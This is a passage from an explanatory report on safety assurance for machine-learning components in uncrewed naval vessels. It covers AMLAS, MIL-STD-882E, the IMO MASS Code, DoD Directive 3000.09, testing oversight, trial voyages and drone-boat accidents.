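3. Data: They check that the pictures are relevant, accurately labelled, balanced and complete. They keep one set, the verification data, separate from the developers.
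4. Learning: Developers record why they chose a network and a training method, then test the candidates.
5. Verification: Testers who are independent of the developers try the chosen network on difficult cases, and add proofs where these are practical.
6. Deployment: Engineers repeat the tests on the hardware that will run the network, and plan how to monitor their assumptions in service.

Requirements can lose some of their meaning in the second stage. Paterson and colleagues replace the requirements for missed signs, false alarms and position errors with one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. If kayaks were a small share of the test pictures, a boat detector could reach that score and still miss every kayak. AMLAS requires engineers to justify the translation. For the example vessel, they would do better to count encounters in which detection came too late, as in claim A.

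The third stage can require a lot of data. The stop-sign example varies six conditions, such as fog and glare, with three or four settings each. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the engineers need pictures of every combination that can occur. A hundred pictures of each would total 172,800, not counting variations in the type of boat or its distance.

The last stage matters because the installed network may differ from the one the testers checked. For example, a small onboard computer may store the weights with fewer digits. Use can also reveal new hazards. When doctors began using a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, its developers had to revise their hazard analysis because the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

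AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to programs that learn by trial and error, an adaptation that a learned planner would need. In it, Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to define precise safety measures or justify the choice of data. They were also still evaluating how well the method works.

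Their published examples come from healthcare, cars and aerospace, but naval engineers have begun to use AMLAS. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) describes work at Thales on naval camera systems that combines AMLAS with STPA and tightens the assurance as the operator's role shrinks. *Maritime*, from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), also reports maritime adoption of both AMLAS and SACE, the centre's method for whole systems. However, Barker and colleagues judged that AMLAS was not yet tailored to the highest levels of assurance.

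Researchers have also built cases for underwater vehicles. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) presents one for a simulated vehicle that inspects offshore structures. The case includes claims about avoiding obstacles and docking safely.

### Matching the effort to the stakes

A full case would be excessive for a cheap drone on an empty coast. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, assesses most hazards by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. Developers can't estimate the probability of a software failure from historical data, so the standard sets the effort required for software according to severity and how much control the software has.

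An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or cost at least $1 million, and marginal if it could cause an injury that makes someone miss a day of work, or a loss of at least $100,000. Anything less is negligible. The table gives the resulting index, where 1 requires the most work.

| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
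|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can detect a fault and intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: a person or another system must complete the command, and independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it informs an operator, who need not act to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
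| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires none of this work.

A collision between the two fast craft could kill someone, so it counts as catastrophic. No operator can reliably intervene in 49 seconds, so without a monitor the planner is autonomous and has index 1. Adding an independent monitor makes the planner semi-autonomous, but the index is still 1, so the planner requires the same work even though the vessel is safer.

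In the encounter between the two ships, an operator has time to confirm each manoeuvre. If there are also independent safeguards, the planner could count as redundant and get index 2. But if the same software handles both encounters, it needs the stricter treatment. A $200,000 survey drone that can hit only rocks has index 3, even if it is fully autonomous. If people kayak in the same water, its index is 1.

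If a team leaves the index 1 tasks unfinished, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a request for formal acceptance of the high risk.

The standard's autonomous category includes time-critical functions, so it can cover a learned planner that acts in seconds. But the required tasks suit ordinary software, and analysing the code reveals little about a neural network. The safety tests are more useful, though the index doesn't determine how many encounters they need. A conventional autopilot and a learned planner may both get index 1, although engineers can check the autopilot much more thoroughly.

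A designer can also lower the index by adding an operator. Kroll and Berzins warn that human supervisors are often ineffective, so a team should have to show that the operator can do the job before claiming the lower index. The standard also ranks procedures and training as the least effective remedies, and advises against relying on them alone when an accident could be critical or catastrophic.

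The standard dates from 2012, and GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a September 2023 revision, Change 1. Slides from NDIA, an American defence-industry association, set out the steps towards a first draft of a new edition, 882F. A US Air Force supplement lists the differences between its software table and the one in Change 1. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists a separate February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems during development. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes work by the US Army's aviation and missile safety office to adapt its risk assessments to AI.

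Barker and colleagues propose another scheme, based on IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. It sets a safety integrity level according to risk. For a function in continuous use, even the lowest level allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, about the same as the example vessel's target. A 2024 technical report, IEC TR 5469, extends the standard to AI with three classes:

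- Class 1: Existing safety standards are sufficient.
- Class 2: Engineers need additional methods, which they can identify.
- Class 3: No known methods reduce the risk enough.

Their example is a collision-avoidance system with a camera-based neural network and a radar. It falls into Class 2 because the neural network doesn't learn during operation and the radar provides redundancy. A controller that kept learning at sea would be in Class 3, and they advise against using one alone for a safety function. Developers could lower its class by restricting the learning or having a simpler system check its decisions.

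This classification is more useful for learned components than the American index because it takes into account whether adequate methods exist. However, the worked example covers only how to specify the training data. It lists the types of object and weather to include and calls for independent labellers, but it doesn't specify how many pictures are enough.

### Which evidence survives a change?

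An owner who retrains the detector, replaces a camera or moves the vessel must decide which parts of the case to rebuild.

| Evidence | Retrained detector | New camera | New sea area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged encounters | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat with local boats, light and weather |
| Planner proof | Keep | Keep if tracks stay accurate enough | Keep if currents and speeds fit the model |
| Simulation search with true positions | Keep | Keep | Repeat with local traffic |
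| Monitor and backup | Keep if they don't use the detector | Check the timing again | Check charts, currents and fallback states |
| Operator tests | Repeat for new kinds of error | Repeat if the display changes | Repeat with local traffic |

Regression tests reduce the repeated work. Engineers can run the retrained detector on recordings of the 3,000 staged encounters, which takes computing time instead of months at sea. They can see which boats the old version found and the new one misses. But a detector that fails once in 1,000 encounters has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If developers try 20 such versions with unrelated errors, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. They therefore need recordings that they haven't used to choose between versions.

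If the planner contains a neural network, engineers can also reuse part of an old proof after retraining. The verifier starts with the splits that worked for the old network and looks for new ones only where the bounds no longer meet the requirement. This helps most when retraining has changed the weights only slightly.

Other tools keep track of the assurance case. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes software that helps engineers update a case when requirements or the system change. *ACCESS* (2024) automates part of the evaluation of a case for an underwater vehicle. Such tools can show that a test report is out of date, but a person still has to judge whether its replacement supports the claim.

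Barker and colleagues would also grant permission in stages, which they call "crawl, walk, run". The example vessel might begin in open water with an operator who approves every manoeuvre. It could then move to busier water, where the operator can veto manoeuvres, and later operate without supervision. Each stage limits the harm while engineers collect evidence for the next. However, a good operator will correct the planner's mistakes before they cause accidents. The engineers must therefore record what the planner proposed and simulate what would have happened if the vessel had followed it. Otherwise, their evidence will show only how well the planner and operator perform together.

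Fasano and Silva (2026), in the Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, studied uncrewed undersea vehicles, which are often out of contact with their operators. They found that naval programmes specify what a vehicle must do but rarely set formal requirements for what it must never do. They propose writing these "negative requirements" into a separate program, the "sidecar", which can block the mission software's decisions. The limits would stay the same when the mission software changes, and engineers would test the vehicle against them after every retraining. A different contractor could write the sidecar, so that the people responsible for performance could not loosen the limits.

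This is sensible for a limit such as never entering a prohibited area, provided the vehicle knows its position. It works less well for a rule against coming within 200 metres of a boat, because the sidecar would have to detect the boat. Several absolute prohibitions together may also rule out every manoeuvre, and no number of tests can show that a vehicle will obey a prohibition "under any conditions". The framework is conceptual, and Fasano and Silva leave testing it on real programmes to future research.

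### Can a case be trusted?

Developers usually write the case for their own system and want it approved, so they may look for evidence that supports the claim and stop when they have enough. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The review also criticised the company that was supposed to provide independent advice.

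Defenders of assurance cases reply that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. This helps only if reviewers have the time, data and authority to attack it. For the example vessel, reviewers should be able to choose some of the staged encounters. The case should also include evidence against its own claims. If the simulation search found 40 failures before the last repair, the case should report them along with the 3,000 successful runs that followed.

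Another objection is that nobody can calculate how much confidence a whole case deserves. Suppose the engineers are 95 percent sure of each of the five claims. They should be 77 percent sure that all five are true if their doubts are independent, but the figure could be from 75 to 95 percent depending on how the doubts overlap. Some of the starting figures, such as the confidence that the hull model is accurate, are only opinions. A single percentage for the case would therefore be misleading, though the calculation shows that engineers can be much less sure of the whole case than of each claim.

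Two pieces of evidence may also depend on the same assumption. Suppose the staged encounters and the simulated traffic both come from AIS records, which leave out most small boats. Neither test includes a kayak, even though the two appear to confirm each other. If each test had an independent 10 percent chance of misleading the engineers, both would mislead them one time in 100. But if the tests share an assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, both will mislead them at least one time in 20.

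Engineers can deal with part of this problem by listing every assumption once and linking it to all the claims that need it. They can do the same with doubts, such as "no test included a kayak", but they should also record who will resolve each one and how. In this case, they could stage encounters with kayaks or keep the vessel out of waters where people use them. If they do neither, a named official has to accept the risk.

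## What do regulators and navies require, and what have trials shown?

For a merchant ship, an official of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, accepts the remaining risk. Flag states now have a common procedure for that decision in the MASS Code, which the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted on 21 May 2026 and which took effect on 1 July. The IMO (2026) announced that the Code would stay voluntary for at least two years so that governments could try it before it became mandatory under SOLAS, the main treaty on merchant ship safety. Under a road map the committee agreed in 2025, work on the mandatory version would begin in 2028, and that version would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

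### Which ships the MASS Code covers

The Code covers cargo ships on international voyages, generally those of at least 500 gross tonnage, on which software or people ashore do some of the crew's work. It applies only where the flag state decides that existing rules are impracticable or insufficient. A fully crewed ship may need a certificate even if it automates only one function, such as collision avoidance. The IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable.

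The IMO excluded high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. The two 15-knot ships that have 12 minutes to avoid each other are therefore typical of the traffic it covers, but it probably doesn't cover either of the two 40-knot craft that have 49 seconds.

A navy may follow the Code voluntarily, but its vessels must obey the COLREGs, which apply to every vessel on the high seas. A merchant officer can therefore expect an uncrewed warship to give way correctly, but has no assurance that anyone tested it under the IMO's procedure.

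### Five steps to a certificate

| Step | What the applicant supplies |
|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design development | A description of the intended operations, a first risk assessment and a proposed basis for approval |
| 2. Preliminary design approval | A full risk assessment, the division of tasks between people and machines, a list of departures from existing rules, and a verification and validation plan |
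| 3. Testing | Test reports that refer back to the plan |
| 4. Final approval | Final design documents and an argument that the ship is as safe as existing rules would make it |
| 5. Operation | Updated documents whenever the design or its assumptions change |

The steps may overlap, and the applicant revises the documents along the way. A novel or risky ship needs more detail than a simple one.

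The applicant and the flag state agree on the criteria for passing. In principle, the ship should be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be, but the Code gives no accident rate for conventional ships. One flag state might use the average of its whole fleet and another its best-run ships, so the same ship could pass under one and fail under the other. The Code limits this problem slightly, because a certificate lapses when the ship changes flag and the new state must satisfy itself that the ship qualifies before issuing another.

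The verification and validation plan is the most important document for engineers. The left column below lists most of what the plan should cover, and the right column gives suggested tests for the example vessel.

| The plan should consider | Possible test |
|---|---|
| High-risk functions | Staged crossings with small boats at dusk |
| Limits and safety constraints | Encounters at the highest permitted speed and wave height |
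| Security features that protect critical parts | An attempt to send false rudder commands |
| Wrong or unexpected inputs, including their order and timing | Radar data that arrive half a second late |
| Reactions to faults | Disconnecting a camera during a turn |
| Fail-safe modes and fallback states | Cutting the radio link in a shipping lane |
| Hazards that the tests themselves create | A check that support boats can stay clear if the vessel turns unexpectedly |

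The plan also needs a timetable, and the flag state should consider regular progress reviews by its own staff and any outside body that checks the work.

This list works well for finding faults in equipment and conventional software, but less well for a neural network. When the detector misses a kayak in glare, no part has failed and the camera has correctly recorded the light that reached it. The plan would cover this danger only if the risk assessment had already identified it.

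The Code is deliberately technology-neutral, so it has no separate rules for learned software. It does not set a maximum error rate for a detector, a minimum number of test encounters or a required level of confidence. Under the Code, all software should be "transparent and explainable" at every stage of its life. That is reasonable to ask of software made of written rules, but nobody can fully achieve it for a network with millions of weights, so a flag state will have to decide what explanation is good enough.

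The Code also leaves a gap around retraining. It aligns its surveys with those for other SOLAS certificates, which can last five years with yearly surveys in between. An owner needs an additional survey after a major modification, which may include a software update that affects "compatibility, security and stability". A retrained detector could meet all three criteria and still miss buoys that the old version found. Another clause calls for testing throughout the software's life. A flag state could therefore insist on regression tests after every retraining, but it would have to write that requirement itself.

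The Code recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale test, but they "should not replace full-scale testing". This is sensible, because simulators reproduce spray, glare and missed radar echoes poorly. However, no full-scale trial of practical length can show that serious failures are rare enough, and the Code doesn't specify how much of the remaining evidence may come from simulation, so the flag state has to make that difficult judgement.

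### Sailing on a provisional certificate

A flag state can issue a provisional certificate that lets a ship begin operations during the third step. The applicant must first test the individual systems, and the flag state must accept the results of any simulations. The flag state also sets where and for how long the ship may operate. The ship should have extra protection during this period, such as a crew that stays on board until the tests are over.

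This lets engineers learn from real traffic at limited risk, but it yields few operating hours. A ship that runs continuously for six months without a serious failure logs about 4,380 hours, enough to show with 95 percent confidence that its serious failure rate is below one per 1,460 hours. The example vessel's target is about 68 times stricter.

Pooling data from many ships would help much more. If 100 ships operated throughout the two voluntary years, they would log about 1.75 million hours. That would be enough to test the target of one failure per 100,000 hours if the ships were similar, their software stayed the same and everyone counted failures the same way, though none of these conditions will hold exactly.

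Under the Code, ships should log enough detail to reconstruct the automation's decisions, and flag states can obtain the logs on request. But owners need to keep them for only 30 days. If governments want the voluntary period to produce failure rates as well as feedback on the paperwork, they will have to collect the logs before owners delete them.

### Testing duties for American weapons

Naval requirements start from the use of force. In the United States the main document is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and the duties described here come from its January 2023 version. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update and put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

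The directive requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. Developmental tests check whether the design works. In operational tests, ordinary military users operate the system under realistic conditions. A faster purchasing route does not exempt a programme from either kind of test.

The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. This condition is harder to meet than any in the MASS Code, and the directive doesn't define "sufficient". It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, as well as "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts that don't contain AI. For AI, officials must develop testable requirements that put the department's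 ethical principles into practice. One principle is that AI should be reliable within defined uses, so someone still has to set a numerical standard of reliability for each weapon.

The Congressional Research Service explains that if machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the weapon must go through testing and evaluation again to show that it has kept its safety features. The consequences of retraining are less clear under the MASS Code.

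Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and again before fielding, and three top officials must approve the weapon each time. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Weekly updates to a detector might each be too small to require a new review, even though fifty of them together could change the detector a great deal.

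Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships with people on board against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review, provided the targets are equipment and not people. Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels are also exempt if their targets are equipment. All these weapons still need testing and ordinary approval.

The practical case for exempting a gun such as Phalanx is good because crews have operated it for decades. The case is weaker for a new gun on an uncrewed vessel with a learned classifier, because that combination has no comparable record. The exemption also relies on a supervisor in the encounters that leave the least time to supervise, as Patriot crews found in 2003.

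Outsiders can't judge how strict the Pentagon's reviews of lethal autonomous weapons are. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). That could mean the military was developing no such weapons, or that every candidate was exempt.

The directive does not cover unarmed craft, so it would not apply to the example vessel if that vessel carried only cameras, even if it were likely to hit kayaks. The US Navy's planned medium-sized vessels may carry weapons or sensors in containers, so the directive could apply to a vessel on one voyage and not on the next, even with the same collision-avoidance software. Other rules, such as the system-safety standard MIL-STD-882E, would have to cover the risk of collision.

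### What the Pentagon tells its testers

The directive sets duties but contains little about method. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, starts from the position that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs can be unpredictable and may change when the input changes slightly. They have too many parameters to explore, and their behaviour depends on the training data in complicated ways. Developers also change the systems quickly, so a test result may apply to a version that no longer exists.

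The guidebook therefore recommends that testers join a project from the start, before developers have fixed the requirements and chosen the data. A tester who joins at the end may find that a requirement such as "detects small craft reliably" is too vague to test. One who joins early can ask for the size of the craft, the detection range and the percentage the system must detect while the designers can still change the camera.

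The guidebook has a section on formal methods, which it presents as a complement to physical tests, not a substitute. This is about right, because complete proofs work well for networks with five inputs but badly for networks that process full-sized pictures. The guidebook is too optimistic in describing formal methods as a way to achieve "more precise validation", because a proof can't show that a planner's specification suits a crowded harbour.

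The first edition also leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, and the testing of generative AI, to later releases. A team whose planner learned by trial and error will therefore find less help in it than a team with an image detector. Because the document is guidance, a programme manager short of time can choose to follow only the convenient parts.

### Who checks the tests?

The directive assigns much of the independent checking to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon office separate from the armed services and their purchasing programmes. It oversees the standards for realistic tests, approves the operational test plans of major programmes, and judges whether the weapons it oversees have passed. It also sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service.

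In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services run their own operational tests, so testing continued, but with less outside scrutiny. If the office kept the same list of programmes, each person would cover about twice as many, and learned systems need more attention than most because their software changes so often.

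The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's strategy for responsible AI. The office that has overseen this work since 2022 has also been short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, citing an investigation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), officials told the auditors that AI projects, including weapons, did not always adhere closely to the department's guidelines. The projects the auditors surveyed included weapons for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage.

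Britain relies heavily on named officials. Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, covers AI systems throughout their lives. It calls for Responsible AI Senior Officers, who must ensure that projects in their part of the ministry follow the ministry's AI principles, one of which requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Naming an official makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked, a habit that contributed to the loss of the Nimrod. But the official still needs a test result, and "demonstrably reliable" is no more exact than "sufficient confidence".

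### Long voyages with few published results

Public accounts of naval trials give distances and dates more often than results. In 2019 the American company Leidos reported that Sea Hunter, a 40-metre trimaran it had built, had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a resident crew. People from an escort vessel went aboard briefly to check the electrical and propulsion systems. Leidos did not say how many times Sea Hunter encountered other ships or how many times people intervened.

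The Pentagon reported in 2021 that another uncrewed vessel, Nomad, had covered 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf of Mexico to the Pacific coast, 98 percent of them in autonomous mode. The US Navy says that four vessels, including Sea Hunter and its sister Seahawk, sailed a combined 46,651 nautical miles around the Pacific from August 2023 to January 2024, mostly in autonomous mode.

Distance can be converted into a rough upper limit on the failure rate. At an assumed average of 10 knots, and supposing that nothing serious went wrong, the figures are:

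| Voyage | Hours | Rate it could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Nomad, 2021 | 442 | More than one serious failure per 147 hours |
| Four vessels, 2023–24 | 4,665 | More than one serious failure per 1,555 hours |

These voyages are good evidence that engines, radio links and navigation can work for months with few people aboard, but weak evidence about avoiding collisions, because most of the Pacific is empty and a vessel can cross it with hardly any encounters. The 98 percent for Nomad has a similar weakness. The other 2 percent is 88 nautical miles, and if people took control in harbours and narrow channels, those were the miles where the automation would have had the most to do. A longer ocean crossing would also raise the percentage without any improvement in the software.

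### Two accidents off California

In August 2025, Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled unexpectedly during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from two competing American companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies.

A few weeks before the collision, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical treatment.

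A person familiar with both events told Reuters that they resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. The report did not give pass criteria for either test or the boats' total running hours, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the accidents.

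The trials show where the testing was weak. A stationary boat is among the simplest obstacles, and hitting one would violate the most basic safety requirement in any simulation. But a simulator that connected each company's planner directly to a model of that company's hull might never reproduce a fault in the messages between two suppliers' programs. Contracts between components would have given engineers a list of those messages to test, including what each program should do when the other stops responding.

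The towing accident belongs in the last row of the MASS Code's plan, among hazards created by the tests. The vessel could capsize the support boat by accepting an engine command while under tow, without detecting or classifying anything. A hazard analysis of when the command "accelerate" would be dangerous should have found this case, and a physical switch that disconnects the throttle during towing would probably have prevented the accident.

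### From trials to the fleet

A year later the US Navy was using such craft in real operations. *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a Corsair, an uncrewed boat made by Saronic, rescued the pilot and gunner of a downed helicopter in the Strait of Hormuz. Hung Cao, the acting navy secretary, said that uncrewed underwater vehicles had also cleared mines there. We can't tell from one successful rescue how often the boat would succeed, or how much of the work an operator did.

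The first uncrewed surface vessel to accompany a carrier strike group sailed with the USS Theodore Roosevelt. Cao gave the date as 8 October 2026, although the carrier had left California in late September. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026) reported that the Navy had confirmed the deployment. Navy spokespeople did not tell Vincent which model the vessel was. Sea Hunter and Seahawk, the original medium-sized prototypes, had entered service with the fleet earlier that year, and Leidos referred questions about them to the Navy.

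Cao called the vessel a "force multiplier" and spoke of having "more guns out there". He spoke briefly and did not say what tests it had passed, what it carried or how closely people would supervise it. The deployment is evidence of the Navy's confidence, but outsiders can't tell how much of that confidence comes from test results. The Navy may still learn a lot from the deployment. An escort must keep station near ships that turn without warning, in much denser traffic than on an ocean crossing, and sailors will see its mistakes at close range.

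Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* considers the loss of the ship that controls the drones, which peacetime trials rarely include. A merchant vessel that loses contact should enter a tested fallback state. In a battle, stopping would make the vessel an easy target, and continuing the mission would leave an armed vessel without its usual supervisor. The Navy would have to choose the response in advance, then test it by cutting the link without warning during an exercise.

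In late October, Seck (2026) reported in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* that the Navy wants drone boats to have a more visible role. At the time, the Navy's second-ranking officer described the value that medium-sized uncrewed vessels could bring to the fleet.

### How much testing should come first?

Some officials want to put autonomous systems into service early and improve them through use. The White House memorandum of June 2026 aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

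There are serious arguments for fielding a system before the evidence for it is complete. Delay can also harm people if they have to clear mines that a machine could have cleared. Some faults appear only in real service, and an opponent may field its own machines in the meantime. Complete evidence doesn't exist for most learned components, so a navy that waited for it would never field most systems that use them.

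Senator Gallego wrote to the Pentagon in June 2026 to object to any change that would compress testing. He warned that a malfunction could kill American or allied troops or local civilians, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. Opponents would then have a reason to provoke such accidents. This is a strong argument against relying on operational use to reveal faults, because the enemy can study the same failures and may find the faults first.

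Suppliers can resist as well. Liang reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026 after the company refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, but it also has commercial and political interests, so neither its refusal nor its consent can replace an independent test.

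Part of the dispute depends on how many vessels are at sea when a fault appears. Suppose every vessel runs the same software for ten hours a day, and finding and repairing a fault takes a month.

| | 5 vessels | 100 vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in the month | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| Chance of seeing a fault that strikes every 500 hours | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Expected failures from that fault | 3 | 60 |
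| Chance of seeing a fault that strikes every 50,000 hours | 3% | 45% |

Five vessels would reveal the common fault within the month, as would a careful trial, so the larger fleet adds almost nothing except 57 more failures. The rare fault is the best argument that supporters of early use have, because five vessels would probably run for years without revealing it. A navy can get most of the benefit by starting small and adding vessels only after it has repaired the common faults.

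The severity of failures matters as much as their number. Developers can reasonably learn from using an unarmed survey boat in a closed area, because they will probably lose only the boat in the first failure. The first failure of an armed vessel near friendly ships may be a missile fired at the wrong target, so its developers should have to satisfy independent testers before it sails.

The MASS Code's provisional certificate would be a useful model for the vessels between these extremes. A navy could approve a few of them for a fixed area and period, with people ready to take control, and let the fleet grow only after an independent office with enough staff to read the logs had examined them.
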